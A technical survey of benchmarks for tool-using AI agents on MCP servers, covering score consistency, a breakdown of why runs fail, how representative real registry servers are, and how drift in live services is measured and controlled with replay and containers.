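| | MCPMark, GPT-5 | Toolathlon, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in every run | 43 | 22 |
| Solved in some runs | 44 | 34 |
| Never solved | 40 | 52 |
| Total | 127 | 108 |

On MCPMark, GPT-5 solved 68.5% of tasks in at least one of four runs (pass@4) but only 33.9% in all four (pass^4). Claude Sonnet 4 was less consistent, solving 57 tasks at least once but only 16 every time. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable here, since succeeding three times in a row is easier than succeeding four times.

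Results also varied widely between services. On MCPMark, GPT-5 solved 76% of PostgreSQL tasks, 58% of file tasks, 48% of GitHub tasks, 43% of browser tasks and 42% of Notion tasks. Grok-4 solved 58% of PostgreSQL tasks and under 3% of Notion tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can easily produce training data for local services such as databases and file systems, but not for remote services with access limits.

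That explanation may be right, but some of the gap between local and remote services could come from how well the servers present their tools. The tasks also differ in difficulty from service to service, and nobody has a common scale for comparing a Notion task with a database query.

The choice of benchmark mattered as much as the choice of service. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on MCPMark, 14 points higher on MCP-Universe and less than one point higher on Toolathlon. The benchmarks use different scaffolds, which may explain part of this variation. Li and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not help GPT-5 on Toolathlon, where it scored 30.6% at the default setting and 29.0% at the high one. On MCPMark's GitHub tasks, however, going from low to high effort raised its score from 27% to 50%. Extra reasoning may help more when the instruction already contains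 most of what the agent needs than when the agent has to look for it, but neither team tested this directly.

In 2025, GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Sonnet 4 on MCPMark, but the two models scored about the same on Toolathlon.

### Why runs fail

In the May 2026 version of their study, Bandi and colleagues classified about 6,900 failed runs by 20 models. For each run, an LLM received the agent's calls and answer, the claims the agent had missed and the expert's working sequence of calls, and picked the main cause of failure from a list of eleven. Problems with understanding, stopping or synthesis accounted for 63.3% of the failures, and problems with tool calls for 36.7%.

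| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding, stopping or synthesis** | **63.3%** | |
| Stopped too early | 18.7% | Answered half of a two-part question |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | Gave the year's total revenue instead of December's average |
| Combined results wrongly | 12.0% | Averaged the wrong column |
| Misread a reply | 7.6% | Took the wrong row from a list |
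| Stated something no tool had returned | 4.1% | Changed 45,000 to 54,000 |
| Reasoned wrongly from correct data | 4.1% | Applied the wrong filter |
| Ignored a condition | 1.7% | Included every year instead of only 2017 |
| **Tool calls** | **36.7%** | |
| Called no tool | 10.5% | Answered from memory |
| Failed to recover from an error | 10.3% | Repeated the same failing call |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% | Searched Wikipedia for a fact in a private database |
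| Used wrong arguments | 6.9% | Misspelled a field name |

The split depends on how one classifies runs in which the model answers from memory. A model that does this has misjudged whether it needs evidence, which is much like stopping too early. If those runs moved to the other group, tool calls would account for only about 26% of failures. The total also gives more weight to weak models, because they fail more often. For o3 Pro, 58% of failures involved tool calls, and in 40% of its failures it never called a tool.

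Other studies support the view that most failures no longer come from invalid calls. In 2025, the strongest models on MCP-Bench already followed the required argument format in more than 98% of calls. On MCPMark, most failed runs ended normally but left the wrong result, including over 80% of the failures of GPT-5 at high effort and Kimi K2. Li and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a model's calls produced errors and its overall success rate, perhaps because a model can learn how a tool works from an error message. For a single model, however, runs with errors usually went worse than runs without them.

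Models make some mistakes because they don't know a tool's quirks. The Yahoo Finance server needs a start date and an end date that differ, but models asking for one day's price often gave the same date twice. Luo and colleagues let models experiment with the tools before the test. GPT-4.1 then solved three more of the 39 browser tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet solved three more of the 40 finance tasks. But Claude did worse on the browser tasks, and GPT-4.1 did no better on the finance tasks.

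Long replies also cause trouble, because a map search or a web page can fill much of the text that a model can process at once. About 15% to 35% of Toolathlon runs, depending on the model, contained an excessively long reply, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. Luo and colleagues added a second agent to summarise the replies, although a summary can leave out a number that the task needs. The summaries helped with location tasks but not with finance or browser tasks, where they sometimes made results worse.

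Bandi and colleagues argue that the newest models now fail at a later stage instead of stopping too early. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 232 of the 1,000 tasks, about 84 of them because it stopped too early and 20 because it combined results wrongly. Opus 4.7 failed 209, with about 8 early stops and 52 errors in combining results. Early stops fell by about 76, but total failures fell by only 23.

This explanation should be treated with caution because GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, from two other companies, have almost the same profile as Opus 4.7. All three stopped early in just under 4% of their failures, compared with at least 11% for each of the other 17 models. They also have unusually high shares of wrong arguments and faulty reasoning, and unusually low shares of wrong tools. Three companies may have fixed the same weakness at about the same time, but the same pattern could also appear if the judge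 had labelled these three models' runs under slightly different conditions. Having people label a sample of the runs without knowing which model produced them would help settle this.

### From 62% to 88%

Of the four benchmarks, only MCP-Atlas has a long series of published scores that runs well into 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, 62.3%, in an early version of the leaderboard by Bandi and colleagues. It scored 69.8% after Scale AI changed the judge and relaxed the limits on runs in April 2026. By late October 2026, the best score under the revised rules was 88.1%, a failure rate of 11.9% compared with 30.2% for Opus 4.5.

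These were the leading models on Scale AI's leaderboard in late October:

| Model | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | 86.2–90.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 85.2–89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 83.7–87.9% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 84.5% | 82.3–86.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | 82.1–86.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 81.3–85.9% |

Scale AI ranks a model below another only if its whole interval lies below the other model's. Under this rule, the first five models in the table share first place. The benchmark clearly separates these five from weaker or older models, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra at 63.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 40.2%, but it is much less useful for choosing among the five.

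Every model attempts the same tasks, so evaluators could compare two models by counting the tasks that each solves and the other doesn't. This can reveal differences that the models' separate confidence intervals hide, because it accounts for variation in task difficulty. The comparison requires each model's result on every task, not only its overall score.

A stricter pass mark would also spread the models out. Bandi and colleagues reported how four leading models of May 2026 would have done with different coverage requirements:

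| Model | Coverage of at least 0.50 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 79.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.6% | 78.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 75.3% | 56.4% |

With a pass mark of 0.50, about one point separates the four models, and Muse Spark is third. With a pass mark of 0.90, Muse Spark leads GPT-5.5 by almost 15 points. The models nearly always get a large part of the answer right and differ mainly in how often they get all of it. The score at 0.90 is probably more relevant for a user who needs a complete answer.

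The private tasks also separate some models more clearly. GPT-5.5 scored 79.4% on the public half of MCP-Atlas and 75.3% overall, which implies about 71% on the private half. Muse Spark scored about 82% on both halves, so its lead over GPT-5.5 was 3 points on the public tasks and almost 11 on the private ones. Bandi and colleagues don't treat such gaps as proof that a model has trained on the public answers, since the public half may suit some models better. Still, the private score is safer to use for any model whose developers could have seen the published tasks.

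The leaderboard does not measure reliability, because Bandi and colleagues ran each model only once per task and so could not calculate pass^k. GPT-5's results on MCPMark show how much a model's successes can vary between attempts. Running all 1,000 tasks four times would be expensive, but running a random sample of 200 four times would give a reasonable estimate for less than the cost of one full run.

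Models with similar scores also differ in speed. In the May 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 71 seconds per task and Muse Spark averaged 121, while their pass rates differed by three points. GLM-5.1 averaged 149 seconds and scored slightly lower than both.

Some of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that a few claims follow from the request only under one of several possible readings, so even a perfect agent would not score 100%. They don't estimate how many tasks this affects. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks were affected, the best possible score would be about 95%, and those tasks would account for more than 40% of the leading model's 119 failures.

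## Surveys of real servers and the tools they offer

MCP-Atlas uses 36 servers, Toolathlon uses 32 and MCPMark uses five. In August 2026 the official MCP registry, a public catalogue in which developers list their servers, had 24,135 entries. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, also searched other directories, package stores and public code, and found 78,302 projects that may be MCP servers. The researchers have not yet measured how many of them are. Each benchmark covers a tiny share of what developers have published, and its builders usually choose servers that they know and that work. If the other servers are very different, a benchmark score may not predict well how a model would do with them.

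### A random draw from the registry

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers from the 7,258 active ones that run locally and come from npm, the main store for JavaScript packages. The random number generator's starting value is published, so anyone can repeat the draw. A program tried once to launch each server, complete the opening handshake and request the tool list. Afsar supplied no passwords or access keys and repaired nothing.

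| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start or complete the handshake | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Missing credentials, which researchers usually blame when they can't run a public server, caused just over a quarter of the failures in this sample. Even with credentials for all 53 servers that needed them, at most 62% of the sample would have started.

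Afsar ran the same program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, and 16 (66.7%) started, compared with 48.8% in the random draw. Afsar treats the 17.9-point gap as the size of the selection effect, but 24 servers are too few for such a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the hand-picked set runs from about 47% to 82%, which includes the random draw's rate. Hand-picked servers probably do start more often, but the data don't show by how much.

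The start rate also depends on which entries the researcher counts. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports that 72.7% of local servers written for Node, the software that runs npm packages, started, as did 86.3% of those in Python. The rates were much lower for less common languages, at 23.5% for Go and 11.9% for Rust. The 7,222 servers in that test were about a third of a larger catalogue. The selection left out copies of other projects, archived projects and servers whose code was unavailable, which probably removed many that would have failed.

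Afsar tried each server only once, so a brief network fault counts as a failure and 48.8% is a lower bound. But a server that starts isn't necessarily usable, because some servers list their tools without a key and then reject every call. This may be why only 13.3% of Afsar's sample stopped for lack of credentials, while *LiveMCPBench* (Mo et al., 2025) reports that most servers need keys or outside accounts.

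Local npm servers made up only 30.7% of the registry in August, and 49.7% of entries existed only as remote services. Remote servers may fail in other ways. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) audited 414 remote servers and, according to Afsar, found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

### Repairing servers until they run

*MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated repair process for security researchers who need thousands of running servers and can't accept losing half of them. An AI agent reads a server's code, works out what software it needs and writes instructions for packaging it in a container. If the build fails, the agent reads the error log, changes the instructions and tries again, up to a limit. A server counts as runnable once its container works and it answers basic requests, such as one for its tool list.

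In December 2025 the collection had 56,053 distinct servers, of which 16,356 (29%) ran. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports 64,611 distinct servers by July 2026, of which more than 37,288 (58%) ran. The later system also repairs faults that appear after a server has started, so the share that ran may have risen because of better repair, not because the servers improved.

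MCPZoo's percentages measure how many published servers can be made to run with enough work, while Afsar's random draw measures how many run once installed, with no further work. The repaired collection would help an evaluator who wants a large and varied set of tools, and its builders suggest using it for agent benchmarks. But a repaired server may behave differently from the one a user would install, and a successful request for the tool list doesn't show that the tools work.

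### What the working servers offer

The 195 servers that started in Afsar's draw offered 2,766 tools. The median server had 8 tools, the largest had 300, and the average was 14.2. Servers in benchmarks tend to be smaller:

| Source | Servers | Tools | Average per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afsar's random draw | 195 | 2,766 | 14.2 |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 8.9 |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 7.5 |
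| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 6.1 |
| MCP-AgentBench | 33 | 188 | 5.7 |

Two very large servers account for some of the difference, but the average in the random draw is still about 12 without them. A model that connects to a large server has to choose among many related tools from the same developer, and these benchmarks probably test that choice less often than models face it in practice.

None of the 2,766 tools had a fatal error in its argument schema, so malformed definitions seem to be rare among servers that start. A valid schema can still cause problems. For example, Gemini's parser could not handle the tool descriptions in MCP-AgentBench.

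Safety annotations were much less common. These are optional labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive, so that an agent can tell whether a call might do damage before making it. In the random draw, 58.8% of tools had none, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set. Developers labelled either all of a server's tools or none of them, so a few large servers can move the percentage a lot. The server with 300 tools accounts for almost 11% of the total.

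Afsar's explanation is that hand-picked sets contain many reference servers, whose developers do add annotations. Popularity alone doesn't seem to make annotations common. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 100 GitHub servers ranked by stars, and only 325 of their 1,856 tools (17.5%) had annotations. An evaluator testing whether agents take care with destructive tools should therefore include tools without annotations.

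### How similar the tool descriptions are

Afsar also compared the 2,766 real tools with those in BFCL and UltraTool, two benchmarks with synthetic tools. The comparison first removes exact repeats, meaning tools with the same name and description. It then turns each remaining tool's text into a list of numbers, one for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, with more weight for rarer ones. The similarity of two tools is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The share of near-duplicates at a threshold *t* is

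$$R(t) = \frac{\text{tools with at least one other tool at similarity } t \text{ or more}}{\text{all distinct tools}}$$

At a threshold of 0.70, the results were:

| Collection | Records | Exact repeats | Near-duplicates among distinct tools | Near-duplicates across servers or questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real MCP tools | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
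| UltraTool (English) | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The exact repeats are mostly harmless, because a benchmark can reuse one tool in many questions. The near-duplicates in BFCL matter more, because almost all of them belong to separate questions, so counting distinct tools overstates the benchmark's variety. These don't make any single question harder, since the model never sees both tools at once. In the real collection, each near-duplicate resembled another tool on its own server, as `list_invoices` and `get_invoice` might. UltraTool had fewer near-duplicates than the real tools did, so the problem is with BFCL, not synthetic tools in general.

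Word overlap is a crude measure. "Retrieve a bug report by its ID" and "Get one issue, given its number" describe nearly the same job but would score close to zero. Afsar also calculated the word weights separately for each collection, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean exactly the same thing in all three. The comparison left out BFCL's multi-turn tools as well. The 0.0% figure across servers therefore doesn't show that real tools are easy to tell apart. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found repeated tool names in 73% of cases in a much larger collection. Afsar's comparison would not count two tools called `search` as near-duplicates if their descriptions were worded differently, but a model connected to both servers could easily confuse them.

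### Faults in tool descriptions

A model chooses tools largely by reading their descriptions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers, all taken from four earlier benchmark studies, so its results apply to the kind of server that evaluators choose. Three language models rated six aspects of each description from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a fault.

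| Fault | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Does not state the tool's limitations | 89.8% |
| Does not explain when or how to use it | 89.3% |
| Does not explain the arguments | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or poor examples | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

In all, 97.1% of the tool descriptions had at least one fault, but a description counts as faulty if it is weak in any one of the six aspects, some of which matter little. The 56% with an unclear purpose are a more serious problem. PayPal's official server, for instance, describes one tool only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers did not score significantly better than those from volunteers.

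To find out whether the faults affect results, Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions of the MCP-Universe tools. They also ran the tools to collect examples of successful and failed calls. Four models then attempted the benchmark's tasks with the new descriptions.

| Model | Tasks solved, original | Tasks solved, rewritten | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, rewritten |
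|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points. Of the 24 combinations of model and field, 13 improved and four got worse. All four models did better on financial tasks. For these tasks, the new text covered quirks such as the Yahoo Finance server's date rule, which had led models to make mistakes in Luo and colleagues' tests.

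Hasan and colleagues ran a proper before-and-after test only for Qwen3-Next. For the other three models, they took the original scores from the MCP-Universe paper instead of rerunning the tasks, and they used a different web search server. GLM-4.5 could not run the repository tasks with the new descriptions, so its two scores are not strictly comparable. Qwen3-Next solved 49 of 231 tasks with the new descriptions, up from 36, a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.02). It also needed fewer steps, while the other three models needed more. The headline finding that better descriptions increase the number of steps by a median of 67% therefore depends entirely on the weaker comparisons. The increase may be partly due to differences in setup, although Qwen3-Next also received a shorter version of the new descriptions, which could help explain why it needed fewer steps.

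Longer descriptions weren't always better. GPT-4.1 solved 67.5% of financial tasks when it saw only each tool's purpose and usage guidelines, and 57.5% when it saw the full descriptions. The full descriptions did best on location tasks, with 31.0% against 20.0%. Removing the examples made no significant difference. Each setting had only one run on a few dozen tasks, so these results don't support a general rule for writing descriptions. They do show that cleaning up a server's descriptions may change the scores as much as switching models would.

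### Published servers and used servers

A benchmark can be realistic if its servers resemble either the ones that developers have published or the ones that people use. A random sample like Afsar's represents published servers. Representing the servers people use requires data on popularity or use, and the two approaches can give very different results.

Afsar did not weight the sample by downloads, so the 37.5% of servers that failed to start may include many abandoned projects that almost nobody installs. For example, suppose a registry lists ten servers. One has 910 downloads and starts. The other nine have ten downloads each, and four of them start. Only half of the servers start, but they account for 950 of the 1,000 downloads, so someone who downloads a server has a 95% chance of getting one that starts.

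*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, and found download counts for the servers behind 42,498 of them. Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the published tools but 90% of downloads. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or clicking in a browser, grew from 27% to 65% of use over the period. This growth weakens the case for leaving out stateful servers, as MCP-AgentBench did, and supports MCPMark's approach.

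Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and people can use remote servers without downloading anything. Tounoussi and colleagues instead examined configuration files that list the servers a software project connects to. They found 9,200 server entries and matched 5,975 of them to known servers. An entry shows that a developer at least decided to try a server, but it doesn't show whether an agent called it.

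GitHub stars are easier to collect, and researchers often use them to remove obscure projects. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) started with 13,555 repositories. Filtering by stars, forks (copies that other developers make) and recent activity left only 470, and manual checks reduced these to 279. This filtering is reasonable for a study of bug reports, which obscure projects rarely attract, but the remaining projects no longer resemble the published population.

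### Why evaluators still choose servers by hand

Choosing servers by hand is right for most benchmarks. If a server doesn't start, the host has no tools to show the model, and the failed run doesn't measure the model's ability. Building a task takes hours even on servers that work well. A benchmark built on widely used servers may also be closer to everyday work than one built on a random sample.

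Other teams also need to be able to repeat the test. Mo and colleagues began with 5,588 server configurations and kept 70 servers that they had checked worked and that need no access keys, so anyone can run them without opening dozens of accounts.

However, a rule against access keys excludes services that require them, including most commercial email, calendars and customer databases. Agents in offices use these services, and mistakes there can be expensive. Toolathlon's local open-source substitutes take more work but keep those kinds of task in the test.

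Evaluators could publish how many servers they rejected at each step and why, so that readers can judge their choices more easily. They could also draw at random from the servers that pass their checks and keep the original descriptions. If they repair a server or rewrite its descriptions, they could run a sample of tasks on both versions to measure how much the change affects the scores.

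## Re-running recorded calls: how live services change and what replay fixes

Servers' replies can change within days, even if an evaluator picks the servers carefully and doesn't modify them. Evaluators call this drift, and it happens when a service returns different data, its developer renames a tool, or the service stops responding. Drift makes it hard to compare scores from different dates. Several groups have measured how fast it happens, and others have built tests that try to avoid it.

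### Why a live test differs from model to model

Suppose an evaluator tests one model on Monday and another on Thursday, and a task asks for the cheapest flight from Oslo to Bergen on Saturday. If the harness looks up the answer at scoring time, it marks both models against the right price. But the task may still be harder for the second model, because the cheapest flight could be at the top of a short list on Monday and on the third page of results by Thursday.

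*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a wrong outcome on a live service is not enough to blame the model. Its example is the fourth version of BFCL, which gives every model the same tools for searching the web and fetching pages but can't control what the searches return. MCP has the same limit because it standardises the format of a reply, not its content.

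Setting up the same starting conditions doesn't always help either. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests in which an agent has to find the cause of a fault in a running cloud system. Even if an evaluator injects exactly the same fault twice, its severity, duration and reach may differ depending on what else the system is doing.

Running each model several times evens out some of this variation, especially if the evaluator alternates between models over the same few hours. It doesn't help when a leaderboard compares a model tested in May with one tested in October. Live services also make pass^k harder to interpret. If an agent succeeds twice and fails the third time, either the agent or the service may have caused the failure.

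### From a successful run to a repeatable test

Replay removes this source of variation by answering an agent's calls from recorded replies instead of the live service. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, built a set of programs that creates such tests automatically:

1. A language model reads the servers' tool lists and writes realistic user goals.
2. An explorer agent pursues each goal on the live servers, with a limit of 12 turns. The harness records its calls and the replies. Servers that can change data run in a sandbox.
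3. When a run succeeds, a model from a different family turns the record into a task. It writes a request that names no tools, and a list of checkpoints, which are the effects that a solution has to produce.
4. A program checks the recorded run against the checkpoints and discards the task if the run doesn't meet them. A separate quality check rejected about a quarter of the drafts in the largest generation run.
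5. The harness gives the request to the models under test and answers their calls from the recording. A program then looks for the required effects in each run.

A checkpoint can require a successful call to one of several interchangeable tools, with particular arguments. It can also require a certain value in a reply or in the agent's final message. A task may forbid some actions, such as deleting a record, and may fix the order of two steps if one depends on the other.

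In the paper's worked example, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The request asks for current ticker information, the latest quarterly earnings and a year of share prices. The explorer made 11 calls, and the model that wrote the task reduced them to six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Ticker information | Call `get_tickers_info` for all three companies |
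| Earnings | Call `get_earnings` for quarterly figures |
| Share prices | Call `download` or `get_price_history` for one year |
| Balance sheets | Call `get_financials` for yearly balance sheets |
| Income statements | Call `get_financials` for yearly income statements |
| Final message | Include certain words, such as "Apple", "earnings" and "balance sheet" |

None of the checkpoints contains a share price, so the task doesn't go out of date when the market moves. The drawback is that the scorer wouldn't detect the error if an agent fetched all the right data and then named the wrong company as the strongest. Kamiński and colleagues say they never grade the final answer, and in this example they only check it for a few words.

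The checkpoints also reflect the explorer's choices. The request doesn't name balance sheets or income statements, but the explorer fetched them, so every other agent has to fetch them too. An agent that judged the companies' health from earnings and ticker data would fail. Kamiński and colleagues audited 100 tasks by hand and judged that all the checkpoints that rested on a successful call were necessary, but they knew which tasks were theirs.

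### What 24 models scored

The full collection has 1,845 tasks on 121 servers, and 88% of them read live data. Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks, 50 from each of 15 categories. The pass^3 scores range from 7% to 51%.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 57.8% | 46.4% |
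| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 25.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 14.5% | 7.2% |

Because the replies are recorded, changes in the live service can't explain the gap between the two columns. DeepSeek-V4 Pro is one point behind Qwen3.7 Max on a single attempt but almost five points behind when all three attempts must succeed, so it is less consistent.

The abstract's conclusion that even the strongest agents solve only about half of the tasks holds for the models tested, which did not include the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. From those companies, the test used GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open Gemma 4 models. The result is therefore weak evidence about the limits of the best agents available in 2026.

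Averaged over all the models, the score fell from 39% on tasks that need a chain of one or two tools to 23% for three or four and 13% for five or more. About half of the missed checkpoints involved a required value that never appeared, and another third involved a required tool that the agent never reached. Agents rarely did anything forbidden. They used a destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available.

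On 31% of the tasks, every model failed, but some of these tasks are faulty. Kamiński and colleagues created part of the collection before they enforced the check in step 4. When they applied it later, 104 of the 750 tasks failed it because their recorded runs didn't meet the tasks' own checkpoints. These 104 tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved. Removing them raises each model's score by about six points and leaves the ranking unchanged.

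Models from many companies wrote the tasks, so a model might do better on tasks from its own family. On average the advantage was only half a point. GLM-5.1 was an exception, scoring 71.9% on tasks from its own family and 46.4% on the rest. Without its own family's tasks, it drops from second place to third.

### How many replies had changed

To measure drift, Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 of the recorded runs on the live servers. A program resent the calls, with no model involved, and 938 calls to 113 servers completed.

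| Result | Share of completed calls |
|---|---|
| Same reply as in the recording | 33% |
| Successful call, different reply | 67% |
| Failure due to a changed tool definition or missing data | 0.4% |

The program identified very little breakage in the servers. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons, and the percentages exclude them because a failure could have been a brief network fault. If all 320 were lasting breakage, the breakage rate would be 26% and only about a quarter of the replies would be unchanged. Repeating the failed calls over several hours would have reduced this uncertainty, but each call got only one retry.

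How often a re-run call returned the same reply depended heavily on the subject. Developer tools gave the same reply 90% of the time, probably because code and documentation are stored in fixed versions. Servers for scholarly and government sources, many of which return ranked search results, did so only 19% to 25% of the time. A live benchmark with many search tasks would therefore change much faster than one about code repositories, although the 90% figure comes from only 29 calls.

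Legal servers account for 46% of completed calls, largely because one publisher runs a family of them. Only 26% of their replies were unchanged. Without them, the overall share of unchanged replies would be just under 40%.

The paper doesn't give the time between the recordings and the repeat, so the 33% can't be converted to a weekly rate. A changed reply also doesn't always change the outcome of a task. For example, a search can return the same document in a different place, and a competent agent will still find it. The experiment shows that exact replies are rarely stable, but not how many tasks became easier, harder or impossible.

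The evaluator's own behaviour can also cause failures that look like drift. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, nine of ten Wikipedia runs failed because the program sent too many requests at once and the service refused them. An evaluator who runs one model's tasks in parallel and another's in sequence could cause the same problem.

### Why other measurements found less change

Two other studies from 2026 give much lower figures, mainly because they measured something else.

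Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, from the end of April to the end of July. The study compares 120 snapshots covering 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records had changed in some way, such as by getting a new version number, and 3.3% had a new description. The records of three-quarters of the servers never changed.

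The registry describes each server in at most 100 characters to help people browse. It doesn't hold the tool definitions that a model sees or the server's replies, so a weather server's record can stay the same for years while the server's replies change every hour.

The study is also a warning against working out a benchmark's shelf life from a daily rate. On a typical day, about 1.47% of records changed. If a different set of servers changed each day, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be

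$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

This estimate is three times the true figure of 11.9%. The calculation fails because the same servers change repeatedly, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. An evaluator who picks several of these servers will have to do far more maintenance than average.

New servers change most often. In a group of 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Afsar reports that the registry grew by 46% between 14 July and 22 August, so many of its servers are new. Evaluators could probably avoid some repairs by choosing servers that are at least a few months old.

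Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect when someone has swapped a tool for a harmful copy, so in *ProbeID* they measured how much the replies of genuine tools vary. They sent generated test calls to 59 read-only tools on 16 servers, three times each, and repeated the calls a day later.

Twelve tools then gave different replies. Six had varied just as much in the original three rounds, and two differed because of errors in the test setup. The other four, or 7% of the 59, had drifted. Three report the weather, and the fourth recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its replies had changed only slightly after a day but completely after 55 days, although the server's version number stayed the same.

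| Study | What it compared | Interval | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiński and colleagues | Replies to calls from successful runs | Not stated | 67% of completed calls |
| Chen and colleagues | Replies to generated calls, beyond normal variation | 24 hours | 4 of 59 tools |
| Bharti | Registry records | 30 days | 11.9% of servers |
| Bharti | Registry descriptions | 30 days | 3.3% of servers |

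The first two rows differ for several reasons. Kamiński's figure counts calls, so tools that an agent uses often weigh more, while the ProbeID figure counts each tool once. ProbeID also excludes variation that was there from the start, even though it affects a live test as much as drift does. Finally, 18 of the 59 tools returned an error on every test call. An error message about an invalid request tends to stay the same even if the data behind the tool changes daily, so the ProbeID rate is probably too low for tasks that people would set.

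Kamiński's measurement is the most relevant for an evaluator with a live benchmark, because the calls it repeated had helped an agent complete a task.

### Ways to keep a test the same

Evaluators have tried five main remedies, and each one fixes a different part of the test.

| Remedy | What stays fixed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the answer at scoring time | The request and the rule for marking it | Models tested on different days see different data |
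| Containers with pinned versions | The main software and any local data | Outside services and unpinned components change |
| Frozen snapshot | Replies to every supported query | Queries outside the snapshot fail |
| Cached or simulated replies | Replies to calls that someone has made before | Simulated replies can be false |
| Replay of one run | The replies in the recording | A valid but different route fails |

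MCP-Universe fetches many of its answers at scoring time. *EverydayBench* (2026) similarly uses a judge to check each claim an agent makes in everyday web tasks against the current version of the page the agent cites. To test the effect of timing, its developers judged one set of finished runs on 77 tasks again after 20 and 30 days. Comparisons between agents stayed largely the same, which is reassuring about late scoring. But the agents' answers were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if two agents see different pages while they work.

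### Containers drift too

Containers are a popular remedy because they don't restrict how the agent works. MCP-Atlas and Toolathlon both use them. But a container preserves only what is inside it, and tasks often download software or read web pages while they run.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, shows how quickly outside changes can break an evaluation. Its tasks run in containers, and people and language models reviewed them thoroughly before version 2.0 was released. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later audited the benchmark and found that 28 tasks needed repair. Twelve of these (43%) had drifted because a software package, online service or web page had changed. Sixteen had instructions that didn't match their tests, and eight had problems such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

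The repairs, released as Terminal-Bench 2.1, changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points and moved some of them by up to three places in the ranking. Drift accounted for little of the change. The published pass rates imply that the average rose from 42% to 45% on the 12 drifted tasks and from 29% to 50% on the other 16.

One reason is that for five of the drifted tasks, the maintainers only had to repair the reference solution, a known correct answer that they use to check that a task still works and that agents don't see. Drift can also inflate scores. In a task about formatting a document, a broken build had left the checking program with nothing to compare against, so it accepted wrong answers. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

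Buchanan and colleagues recommend running the reference solution regularly, since every case of drift they found had broken it. This simple automatic check worked better here than using language models as auditors, which often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. The check can still miss a change that makes a task easier or harder without breaking the reference solution.

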